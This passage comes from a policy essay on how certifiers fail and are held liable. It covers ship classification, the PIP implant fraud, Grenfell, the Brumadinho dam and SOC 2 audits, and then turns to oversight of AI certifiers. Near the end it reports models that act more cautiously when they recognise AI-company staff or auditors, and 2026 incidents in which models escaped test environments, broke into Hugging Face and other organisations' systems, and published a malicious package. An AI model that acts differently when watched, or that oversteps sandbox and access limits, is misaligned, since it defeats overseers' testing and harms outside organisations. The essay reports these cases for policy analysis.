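An official investigation can expose poor certification much sooner than a lawsuit. The American cargo ship El Faro sank near the Bahamas in Hurricane Joaquin on 1 October 2015, killing all 33 people aboard. The US Coast Guard and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated separately and published their reports in 2017. The NTSB attributed the sinking mainly to the captain, who had sailed too close to the storm, and criticised the ship's operator for weak safety management.

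ABS had inspected the El Faro on the government's behalf under the Alternate Compliance Program, which lets surveys by approved classification societies replace much of the Coast Guard's own inspection. The Coast Guard's investigators found serious weaknesses in this work. Inspectors who examined the El Faro's sister ship, the El Yunque, found badly corroded ventilation trunks, a defect that earlier inspections had evidently missed for years.

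The investigators also criticised the Coast Guard for supervising the societies poorly. The United States has far more maritime expertise than most flag states, so its failure is a warning to governments that hope to delegate inspection and then largely ignore it. In 2018 Congress passed a law requiring closer oversight.

No court ruled on whether ABS was liable for the deaths. Plaintiffs would have had to link a particular defect that ABS missed to the sinking, which is difficult when a ship has gone down in a hurricane. The Coast Guard did not need that proof to conclude that its inspection scheme was working badly. But victims receive no compensation from an investigation, and the certifier loses money only if clients or regulators act on the findings.

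### How the EU supervises recognised organisations

The EU can act against a classification society before a disaster happens. Under Regulation 391/2009, a member state may delegate work only to societies that the EU has recognised. The European Commission reassesses each recognised society at least every two years, together with the member state that proposed it. The Commission can demand corrections, impose fines and, for the worst failures, withdraw recognition. The regulation also requires recognised societies to maintain an independent body that assesses and certifies their quality systems.

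A society that lost recognition would lose its work for every EU flag, which should worry it more than most lawsuits. The threat is less credible against the largest societies because thousands of ships would need new certificates at once. Fines matter because they let the Commission punish a large society without disrupting the trade that depends on it.

Directive 2009/15/EC covers the money a member state can recover. If a court makes the state pay for an accident that its recognised organisation caused, the state can claim compensation from the organisation in proportion to the organisation's share of the blame:

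| The organisation's fault | Harm | What the state can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate act or gross negligence | Any loss, injury or death | No limit |
| Negligence or recklessness | Injury or death | The state may set a limit |
| Negligence or recklessness | Damage to property | The state may set a limit |

De Bruyne criticises the directive for leaving "reckless" and "gross negligence" undefined, although the difference between them can decide whether a limit applies. The directive also does nothing directly for victims, who still have to rely on national law.

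A state can use this right only after a court has held it liable, and national laws differ on when that can happen. Ulfbeck and Møllmann note that Danish law expressly exempts the country's maritime authority from liability for the faults of a society it has authorised. The state then has nothing to recover. German law, by contrast, can protect a private body from direct claims when it exercises public functions, which leaves the state as the defendant.

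Recital 16, in the directive's introduction, says that immunity belongs to states and that they cannot delegate it. The EU court cited this in the RINA case as a sign of what legislators intended. But recitals are not binding, and the Genoa court had refused to apply this one in 2012 because Italy had not written it into its law.

### Should certifiers' liability be limited?

Supporters of limits on liability point out that losses can far exceed fees. ABS charged $85,000 for work on a ship whose owner later claimed $264 million, about 3,100 times the fee. Supporters argue that if a society had to pay for every disaster it might have prevented, it would need to charge far more or stop certifying risky ships. An NKK executive told the House of Lords that he doubted the society could survive claims like the one over the Nicholas H.

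On NKK's own figures, one successful claim of $5.7 million a year, spread over 14,500 surveys, would cost roughly $390 per survey. That would probably not end the service, which supports Lord Lloyd's scepticism. A $1 billion oil spill every ten years would cost an average of $100 million a year, or almost $6,900 per survey. The spill might also happen in the first year, leaving the society with the whole bill before it had collected the money. The argument for limiting liability is therefore much stronger for rare catastrophes than for ordinary cargo claims.

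De Bruyne counters that a certifier has too little reason to prevent mistakes if other people bear the cost. Suppose better inspections cost a classification society $2 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. They prevent an expected $5 million in harm each year, which is more than they cost. But if the law caps the society's liability at $50 million, the inspections save it only $250,000 a year in expected damages, so it will skip them unless it fears for its reputation. In this example, the cap would have to exceed $400 million for the inspections to save the society money.

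This assumes that certifiers respond to the threat of lawsuits. De Bruyne acknowledges that several studies have found weaker effects than the theory predicts. His best evidence comes from American hospitals, where Zabinski and Black found that preventable harm to patients rose after states capped malpractice damages. Hospitals differ from classification societies in many ways, but both are organisations that can plan around legal risk. De Bruyne reasons that a commercial certifier is more likely to plan this way than a driver, who already has his own safety to think about.

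Insurance complicates both arguments. It lets a society survive a large claim, but unless careless societies pay higher premiums, they have little more reason to improve their surveys than they would under a liability limit.

Capping liability for ordinary carelessness but not for gross negligence, as in the EU directive, is a sensible compromise. It protects a society from ruin over one surveyor's honest mistake, but not from the consequences of knowingly passing a dangerous ship. Its weakness is that victims must prove the more serious fault to recover all their losses, as Spain failed to do against ABS. That can be hard because most of the evidence about a survey is in the society's own files.

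De Bruyne suggests reversing the burden of proof, so that the society would have to prove it had been careful. That would give it a reason to keep good records of what each surveyor saw and why the ship passed. It could also encourage the society to write paperwork mainly for judges, which is one form of the defensive behaviour that worried Lord Steyn.

The liability limit also determines who bears the losses above it. A cargo owner can insure its goods for their full value. The families of the Al Salam Boccaccio 98's passengers, many of whom were migrant workers, had no comparable protection, so a limit that is fair to insured traders could leave those families with much of the loss. For deaths and injuries, legislators could set a higher limit than for property, or no limit.

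## Failures of product and factory certifiers

Women with certified breast implants, workers in a certified factory and residents behind certified cladding had as little say in choosing the certifier as the ferry's passengers did. When a certificate fails people like these, at least one of four things has usually gone wrong:

- The certificate covered the wrong thing, such as a company's procedures when the danger lay in its product.
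- The client deceived the assessor.
- The assessor ignored evidence, including evidence within easy reach.
- Readers took the certificate to mean more than it said.

These failures call for different remedies. Fining an auditor who followed the scheme will not fix a scheme that covers the wrong things, and a better scheme achieves little if auditors miss obvious problems. Most of the disasters below had more than one cause, and certifiers and victims usually disagree about which mattered most.

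### The wrong gel

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a manufacturer in southern France, filled breast implants with cheap, unapproved silicone gel. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reports that PIP sold almost a million defective implants between 2001 and 2010 and puts the number of victims at 400,000, mainly in Latin America. By 2015, about 7,500 of the 30,000 women with PIP implants in France had suffered a problem such as leaking gel or inflammation.

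The implants needed a notified body's approval to carry the CE mark, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court, describes the certifier's work in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking implants, in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. When the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, PIP also had to submit the design. It did so on 25 February 2004, and TÜV Rheinland issued a certificate 19 days later. The design file specified a gel from the supplier Nusil.

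TÜV Rheinland has maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could make a similar argument after an accident involving a certified company's AI.

PIP began using the unapproved gel in October 2002. Employees hid it whenever they heard an audit was coming and removed purchases of it from the company's computer records. A French appeal court later convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud and of swindling TÜV Rheinland, and sentenced him to four years in prison.

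PIP therefore deceived its certifier, but it never falsified its records of the approved gel, and those records revealed the fraud. Purchases dropped sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP bought none, although it made about 20,000 of the implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together. Assuming 300 grams per implant, PIP would have needed six tonnes of Nusil gel, all of it from stock. Auditors visited in November 2004, and some of them later told investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit.

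TÜV Rheinland's lawyers argued that the gap was harder to spot than it sounds, because PIP bought many materials, including seven other Nusil gels. An auditor would have had to pick out one gel, match it to one type of implant and allow for stock and cancelled orders. This argument would be stronger if PIP had bought some of the gel in 2004, but it bought none. The lawyers also said that until late 2009 PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers'.

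The auditors had other warnings too. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a ruling in a parallel case, describes serious and recurring problems with sterilisation and complaint handling. Auditors from TÜV Rheinland's French affiliate recorded these problems but downplayed them, recommended keeping the certificate, and grew steadily closer to the client. The lower court had noted that two of the auditors also handled the financial side of the certification. TÜV Rheinland objected that this did not show a lack of independence, and that most of the events the court relied on came after 2006. The courts had to decide only whether the auditors had been careless, not whether fees had made them lenient.

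### When must a certifier look harder?

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Germany's federal court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or read business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. The court added that notified bodies' work is meant to protect the people who use the devices, whereas the Dutch supreme court had read barge-inspection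 rules more narrowly. The EU court left the conditions for damages to national law. Schmitt lost her case in Germany a few months later.

A hypothetical example supports requiring auditors to investigate when they find evidence of possible fraud. Suppose 10 of 10,000 certified factories are committing fraud and all 10 have gaps in their purchase records, but so do 2% of honest factories, because of poor bookkeeping. Of the roughly 210 factories with gaps, only one in 21 would be fraudulent, so withdrawing all their certificates would mostly punish honest firms. Surprise visits to those 210 would catch all 10 frauds with about 2% of the visits needed to inspect every factory.

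The rule is weak because a certifier who looks at very little will find little evidence, and so may never have to look harder. The French courts largely closed this gap by ruling that records the auditors had examined counted as evidence, even if the auditors had missed the problem. EU legislators went further in the Medical Device Regulation, which replaced the rules in Schmitt's case and requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

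### Thirteen years in the French courts

French judges have changed their minds about TÜV Rheinland several times, in cases brought by different groups of women and distributors.

| Date | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV Rheinland liable |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not liable; hundreds of women had to repay damages |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Overturned the 2015 decision |
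| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Liable in a second set of cases |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable, but only from September 2006 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Breach of duty confirmed; other questions sent to the Lyon appeal court |

By contrast, German courts had rejected every PIP claim they decided before the Schmitt ruling, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. The same certifier therefore faced very different risks for the same work under the same EU directive, depending on where a patient sued.

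The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) reports that, in its February 2021 decisions, the court accepted 13,456 women's claims and turned away 6,205 because the women's documents did not show that they had the model TÜV Rheinland had certified. Victims may therefore need to keep proof of exactly which product they received, which could be very difficult for users of an AI system that changes every few weeks.

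In 2023 the Cour de cassation left the Lyon court of appeal to decide when TÜV Rheinland's responsibility began. The Aix court had dated it from April 2001, which made no sense because the fraud started in late 2002 and the audit that should have caught it took place in November 2004. The Paris court chose September 2006, although purchases had been missing from the records since 2004. The date matters to any woman who received her implants before a careful auditor could have discovered the fraud.

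The 2023 rulings also helped foreign victims. Most of the women named in the Paris case lived in Venezuela, where EU law does not apply. The Cour de cassation held that people outside the EU also trust the CE mark and can claim for harm caused by the certifier's failings. It also recognised the anxiety of women who had learned that their implants might rupture early. The rulings apply French law to one kind of product, but they give foreign buyers who rely on a European certificate a useful argument.

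The Cour de cassation kept to this position in its latest decisions, from January and June 2024, which held that a certifier can be liable if circumstances called for an inspection that could have revealed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025, in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*).

In February 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to the victims' lawyers in Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). If all 13,456 women accepted in 2021 received that average, TÜV Rheinland would owe about €223 million. Thirteen awards are too few to predict the final bill, but a sum that size would worry most certifiers. Payment has been slow. In 2023, 13 years after inspectors found the gel, TÜV Rheinland's lawyer said thousands of individual medical assessments were still under way. She also complained that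 the courts were pursuing the company that checked procedures, even though PIP had committed the fraud.

### A labour certificate three weeks before a fire

On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped by barred windows and locked exits. Three weeks earlier, RINA Services had certified the factory under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. Social Accountability International, an American non-profit, owns the standard. RINA Services belongs to the same Italian group as the classification society that certified the Al Salam Boccaccio 98.

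RINA used a local subcontractor to inspect the factory, a practice that the IMO's rules for ship surveys would generally forbid. RINA therefore issued the certificate with weaker ties to the people who had seen the building. Western buyers, who saw an Italian certifier's name, could easily have missed the use of a subcontractor.

Nobody has established in court what the inspectors saw. The factory's managers may have deceived the assessor by unlocking the exits for the visit, but bars on windows are harder to hide. The certificate was also so recent that a sound building is unlikely to have fallen into disrepair since the inspection. A Karachi court found in 2020 that arsonists had started the fire, but this does not explain why so many people could not get out.

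Survivors and their supporters first pursued the factory's main customer, the German discount retailer KiK. In 2016 KiK agreed to pay a further $5.15 million in compensation. A separate lawsuit against KiK in Dortmund failed in 2019 because the time limit for claims under Pakistani law had expired.

The campaigners then filed a complaint against RINA with Italy's National Contact Point, a government office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGO coalition files OECD complaint with Italian NCP against auditor RINA*, the September 2018 complaint alleged that RINA and its subcontractor had failed to detect and act on safety and labour abuses. National Contact Points can mediate and make recommendations, but they cannot order anyone to pay.

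After months of talks, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have paid the families and required it to improve its audits, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*. The campaign was one of the complainants, so its account is partisan. The Contact Point closed the case in December 2020 by recommending that RINA make a "humanitarian gesture" (Clean Clothes Campaign, *Italy*, 2020). The campaign later said that its attempts from March 2021 to discuss this with RINA had produced no result.

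The retailer KiK paid, but the certifier RINA apparently did not, even though retailers were supposed to rely on its certificate to know whether the factory was safe. Shoppers could boycott KiK. RINA's clients were factories and shipowners, and few of them would leave because of a campaign on behalf of garment workers.

### The cladding on Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire killed 72 people in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London. The flames spread up the outside through Reynobond 55 PE cladding panels, which had thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. A French subsidiary of the American company Arconic made the panels. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private certifier of building products, had issued a certificate for them in 2008.

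Builders could rivet the panels flat or fold them into hanging trays called cassettes, which were used on Grenfell Tower. Arconic had test results showing that the cassettes performed much worse in a fire than the riveted panels. It did not give those results to the BBA, whose certificate covered both forms without distinguishing between them.

The public inquiry into the fire published its Phase 2 report in September 2024. It concluded that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger from the market, which Arconic denies. But it also blamed the BBA, whose incompetence it found was largely why the dishonest strategies of Arconic and of Kingspan, an insulation maker, had succeeded. It found too that the BBA had failed to manage the conflict between keeping its customers and examining their products rigorously.

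The BBA made matters worse by writing in the certificate that the panels could be regarded as having a "Class 0" surface. This rating concerns how a surface behaves in a fire and gives little information about a core that melts and burns behind it. Many people in the construction industry nevertheless took Class 0 as a sign that a product was suitable for tall buildings.

The Inquiry also found that assessments by UKAS, the national accreditor, which had accredited the BBA, lacked rigour and relied too heavily on the candour of the organisations being assessed. This matters for AI because UKAS also accredits certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. If a developer withholds a bad test result from its certifier, an accreditor that mainly checks the certifier's files is unlikely to find it.

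The Inquiry had no power to decide civil or criminal liability, so the BBA's only penalty from it was public criticism. That criticism came seven years after the fire, but the Inquiry probably explained the failures more fully than a lawsuit would have, because it examined the manufacturer, certifier, accreditor and builders together.

### A dam with too little margin

Prosecutors say that engineers at TÜV SÜD, a German company separate from TÜV Rheinland, declared a dam stable even though they knew it was unsafe. This is a more serious accusation than missing a client's fraud.

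A dam holding waste from the mining company Vale's iron-ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed on 25 January 2019, killing 270 people. In June and September 2018, TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary had signed declarations that the dam was stable. Brazilian law required these declarations, so they had legal force as well as commercial value.

Engineers describe a dam's stability with a safety factor, which is the strength available to hold it up divided by the load pushing it towards failure:

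safety factor = available strength ÷ load

The dam would be on the point of failing at a safety factor of 1.0. TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09 for liquefaction, in which wet waste suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. At 1.09, the dam would fail if its real strength were just over 8% lower than the engineers had estimated, compared with about 23% at 1.3. An error of 8% is entirely possible when estimating the strength of old mine waste.

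In emails from May 2018 that investigators obtained, a TÜV SÜD engineer warned colleagues that the dam would probably not pass and expected Vale to press them to sign. Prosecutors also allege that Vale had replaced other engineers who would not vouch for the dam. If that is true, Vale looked for an assessor who would approve the dam until it found one. An expert panel commissioned by Vale concluded that liquefaction caused the collapse and that the dam's instruments had given no warning. TÜV SÜD's calculation was therefore probably the clearest warning available.

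TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility and says its declarations complied with the rules. In 2020 state prosecutors charged 16 people, including five from TÜV SÜD, with homicide, and charged both TÜV SÜD and Vale with environmental crimes. The case then moved to the federal courts, and prosecutors had to refile it in 2023. The federal court scheduled hearings from February 2026 until May 2027, so a verdict could come more than eight years after the collapse. Relatives and the municipality have also sued TÜV SÜD in Munich, where the first hearing was in September 2021. Vale, by contrast, agreed in 2021 to pay about $7 billion to repair the damage.

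TÜV SÜD has kept growing despite the accusations. Its annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2025*, shows that revenue rose every year from €2.67 billion in 2021 to €3.64 billion in 2025, an increase of 36%. Revenue might have grown faster without the scandal, and these figures do not cover the first two years after the collapse, but they provide little evidence that customers abandon a certifier after a disaster. Companies that want their lifts or factories inspected may not care about a collapse at a Brazilian mine.

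### SOC 2 reports and the Delve allegations

In software, poor certification rarely produces a visible disaster, so problems tend to emerge through leaks. In March 2026 an anonymous blogger called DeepDelver accused Delve, an American start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, of selling fake compliance. DeepDelver's *Delve* describes clients who had to do little more than adopt pre-filled forms and click "save".

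According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the central allegation is that audit conclusions existed before the end of the period they were supposed to cover, which would make a Type 2 report worthless. DeepDelver also alleges that reports marked controls as effective when evidence on matters such as access reviews and logging was missing.

Delve denies the allegations. It says that it does not issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates.

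The allegations draw on draft reports leaked in late 2025. Captain Compliance, which sells compliance software itself, says in *The Delve Scandal* that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports used the same template. That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, since accountants reuse standard wording and many small software firms have similar controls. Captain Compliance also describes test results appearing in a report before the client had supplied any evidence, which would be much harder to explain. But the leaked reports were drafts, so they would need to be compared with the final versions and the auditors' working papers to find out whether anybody did the tests later. No court or regulator appears to have made that comparison in public.

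Inc. reports that Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced moves to Delve's competitors without waiting for proof of the allegations against Delve. Lovable also has an AIUC-1 certificate. Nothing suggests that its agent was unsafe, but a procurement department that had accepted both the certificate and Lovable's compliance document from Delve would have had reason to check how much the certificate relied on that document.

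The AICPA, whose criteria are used in SOC 2 reports, has responded cautiously. *System and Organization Controls* says the AICPA is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name. The AICPA promises to act against members who broke professional standards or were not enrolled in peer review, in which accountants check one another's work. It can also refer unlicensed firms to state authorities. The notice mentions no penalty for the vendor, which may be neither an accountant nor a member. A software company can therefore influence how auditors gather evidence even though the profession has little power to discipline it.

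*AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the AICPA is taking comments on its new SOC 2 criteria until 15 January 2027. But better criteria would not help if an auditor approved a report without testing anything. The AICPA announced its joint certification with AIUC only seven months after the Delve story broke, so any weakness in how accountants work with software vendors could carry over to AI.

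Even an honest SOC 2 report provides less assurance than many buyers assume. Corporate Compliance Insights points out that it confirms only that particular controls worked during a set period and was never meant to guarantee security. A supplier could be breached through a system outside the report's scope even if the accountant made no mistake.

### Comparing the failures

The rate at which certificates fail cannot be calculated from these cases. They are well known because something went badly wrong, so they exclude bad certificates that never led to an accident. Nobody has counted the total number of certificates in these industries on a common basis, either. Researchers in Gujarat could estimate how often auditors misreported pollution because they re-measured a sample of plants, including many where nothing dramatic had happened.

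Disasters can also make warnings look clearer than they were. An auditor sees a purchase record or email among hundreds of others, while investigators later know which one to look for. This objection applies less to PIP's missing gel and the dam's safety factor, because the assessors had a specific reason to check both.

The table groups the cases by their main failures and ends with the two whose facts are still disputed. PIP and Grenfell appear more than once.

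| Failure | Case | Warning signs | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate covered the wrong thing | PIP | Approval rested on procedures and a design file, without tests of finished implants | None for this alone, since the EU court found no general duty to test devices |
| Client deceived the assessor | PIP | Audits announced in advance | Prison sentence for PIP's founder |
| Client deceived the assessor | Grenfell | No separate fire-test results for the cassettes | Public criticism of Arconic and the BBA |
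| Assessor ignored evidence | PIP | No purchases of approved gel in 2004 | Damages in France, with some questions still before the Lyon court |
| Assessor ignored evidence (alleged) | Brumadinho | Safety factor of 1.09 against a recommended 1.3 | Criminal charges in Brazil and lawsuits in Germany |
| Readers took it to mean more than it said | Grenfell | A rating for the surface of a panel with a flammable core | Public criticism of the BBA |
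| In dispute | Ali Enterprises | Barred windows; inspection by a subcontractor | A recommended "humanitarian gesture" |
| In dispute | Delve | Conclusions allegedly written before the evidence arrived | Lost clients; AICPA looking into the allegations |

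## Safeguards that could work for AI certifiers

Most ideas for keeping AI certifiers honest come from other industries, so it matters how closely certifying AI resembles certifying ships and medical implants or auditing company accounts. The resemblance is strong where problems come from financial incentives. AI developers mostly choose and pay their assessors, can often try another after a refusal, and sell to foreign buyers who never see the assessor's work. A safeguard that changes those incentives in another industry should also change them in AI.

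### Where the comparison breaks down

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. A good survey of a ship's hull stays roughly true for months because the hull corrodes slowly, but a company that updates its AI agent every three weeks would release about four versions between AIUC-1's quarterly tests. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding should list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

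Assessors also lack agreed ways of measuring many AI risks. A classification society's rules specify how thick a steel plate must be, and a surveyor can measure it. Kalkar and colleagues want a standards body to separate the criteria that AI evaluators can already check reliably from those they can't, and evaluators to admit when no validated method exists. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits and consider the top two unachievable for now. Only the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the developer, so a developer that set out to deceive its certifier, as PIP did, might well succeed.

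An AI model that recognises an audit may also mislead the assessor without anyone at the company intending it, whereas PIP's employees had to hide the unapproved gel before each audit. In August 2026 the evaluator Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI-company staff more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which would make the behaviour harder for an assessor to spot.

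A surveyor can learn a lot about a ship by climbing into it, but an assessor of frontier models needs the developer's confidential records and, above all, time with its staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. However, auditors who spend months among a developer's employees may grow reluctant to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, calls the embedding of auditors "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

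A public laboratory could test AI products already on sale, whoever certified them, much as port inspectors check ships. It could warn buyers about a dangerous model but, unlike an inspector who can detain a ship, it couldn't stop people from using copies they had already downloaded.

### The 2026 break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

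Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, and the company later found a fourth. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.

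OpenAI and Anthropic both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page, the company's management system covers its consumer and business AI products and models. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) dates Anthropic's entry to October 2025, and Anthropic lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products.

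Neither certificate guaranteed that a model would stay inside a test environment. An auditor could have found the risk register, the testing procedure and the records in good order while a partner's network was open to the internet. Google says on its ISO/IEC 42001 page that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". EY CertifyPoint certified Google's quality management under a different ISO standard, and states on the certificate that the document is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the company.

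The break-ins therefore suggest that a buyer worried about a model's behaviour needs a test of the model as well as a certificate. They are poor evidence that the certifiers were careless, since nobody has shown that either developer lacked a procedure the standard requires.

Even a test of the model might have missed the problem. Anthropic said in September that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no solution within the permitted scope. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure, but after further experiments it blamed recklessness and biased reasoning in the models. An outside assessor, however independent, would probably have passed the models too if it had used the same tests before release.

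### Supervising the assessors

American accountants lost much of their freedom to supervise themselves after the Enron scandal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors read the files from some of a firm's audits to check whether the auditors gathered enough evidence to support their opinion, so auditors know that someone else may read their work. The board publishes reports on its inspections and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

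Inspecting auditors seems to improve their audits. Some foreign governments have barred the PCAOB from inspecting their auditors, which gives researchers a comparison group. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect did better audits of foreign companies listed in the United States. Countries that bar inspectors may differ in other ways, so this comparison alone isn't conclusive. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) looked at companies in 55 countries that used foreign auditors but were not listed in the United States. Their audits also improved after the PCAOB first inspected their auditor, beyond any effect of the threat of inspection. If AI assessors respond the same way, one country's inspections could benefit buyers in countries that have no inspectors.

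Investors also take notice of inspection reports on auditors. According to CFO, a finance magazine, Nemit Shroff of MIT found that companies raised significantly more outside capital after the PCAOB disclosed its inspection report on their auditor. How much their fundraising changed depended on what the report contained.

*Insights into auditor public oversight boards* concludes that the weight of evidence favours inspections but notes that they have strong critics. Researchers have to infer audit quality from indirect measures. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) reports auditors' objection that many of the faults inspectors find are merely differences in professional judgement. AI assessors could make the same complaint with more justification, since their field has fewer settled methods.

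Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar body for independent verification organisations. It would leave evaluations to the assessors and approve each one only for particular kinds of work, so a firm qualified to evaluate AI tutors could not automatically test a model's hacking skills. It would then check a mix of random jobs, high-stakes jobs and jobs that had drawn credible complaints. An assessor whose conclusions lacked support would have to repeat the analysis at its own expense. An assessor with serious or repeated faults would be barred from new work and could lose its approval. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", run as a non-profit whose standards need government approval.

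The earlier formula shows how much re-checks could achieve. A lenient certifier stood to keep $10 million in fees and faced a 5% chance of an exposure that would cost it $100 million. Let *r* be the share of jobs the supervisor re-checks and *d* the chance that a re-check detects leniency. If the two routes to exposure are independent, the chance of exposure becomes

*p* = 1 − 0.95 × (1 − *r* × *d*)

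| Jobs re-checked (*r*) | Chance of detection (*d*) | Chance of exposure (*p*) | Expected loss | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5% | $5m | Yes |
| 20% | 60% | 16.4% | $16.4m | No |
| 20% | 25% | 9.75% | $9.75m | Yes, barely |
| 40% | 25% | 14.5% | $14.5m | No |

A supervisor can make up for mediocre re-checks by doing them more often, but not if the test misses the danger altogether, because the supervisor would then repeat the assessor's mistake.

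Repeating tests is also more reliable than reading files. The Grenfell inquiry found that UKAS relied too much on the candour of the organisations it assessed, whereas the re-checkers in Gujarat measured the smoke themselves. An AI supervisor could repeat a test only if the developer had kept the exact version that the assessor examined. A rule requiring developers to keep that version for a few years would make this possible and cost little.

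Supervisors can't fix a law that requires the wrong audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says that a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Foreign assessors are also harder to supervise, because their governments may keep inspectors out. China gave the PCAOB full access only in 2022, after the US Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges.

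### How browsers drop a certificate authority

On the web, a few companies have shown that those who rely on a certifier can punish it without a court or regulator. Visitors to a bank's website need to know that the site belongs to the bank. Private firms called certificate authorities check who controls a web address and issue a digital certificate for it. Each browser uses a list of the authorities it trusts. If a site's certificate comes from anyone else, the browser shows a full-page warning, and most visitors presumably leave.

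In 2011 an intruder broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and it was bankrupt within weeks. In 2017, after a dispute over certificates issued without proper checks, Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop accepting certificates from Symantec, a far larger authority. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

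The Entrust case shows how browser makers can remove a large certificate authority without breaking much of the web. In June 2024, Google (2024) said it had seen six years of compliance failures, unmet promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress. Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after 11 November 2024 but accept older ones until they expired, which gave website owners time to buy replacements from many other authorities. Companies could also override the block on their own computers. In Entrust's response, *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) wrote that the company was disappointed but understood what had led to the decision and was committed to improving.

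Several things made this possible. A handful of browsers serve almost everyone, so an authority they reject can't find enough customers elsewhere. Browsers check every certificate automatically, while a human buyer might forget to check. Website owners can switch authorities cheaply. Browser makers also have good information, because Google and Mozilla require authorities to report incidents in a public database, as Censys' *The removal of Entrust from Chrome’s Root Store* explains.

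However, the power to refuse has only moved to the browser makers. DigiCert, which gains when a competitor loses trust, points out that they make these decisions, not the industry forum where they meet with certificate authorities. Google makes a browser and runs a certificate authority, so it is judging its competitors. An authority that thinks a decision is unfair has no obvious place to appeal. Outsiders can at least use the public record of incidents to check whether the stated reasons are true.

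### Who could do this for AI?

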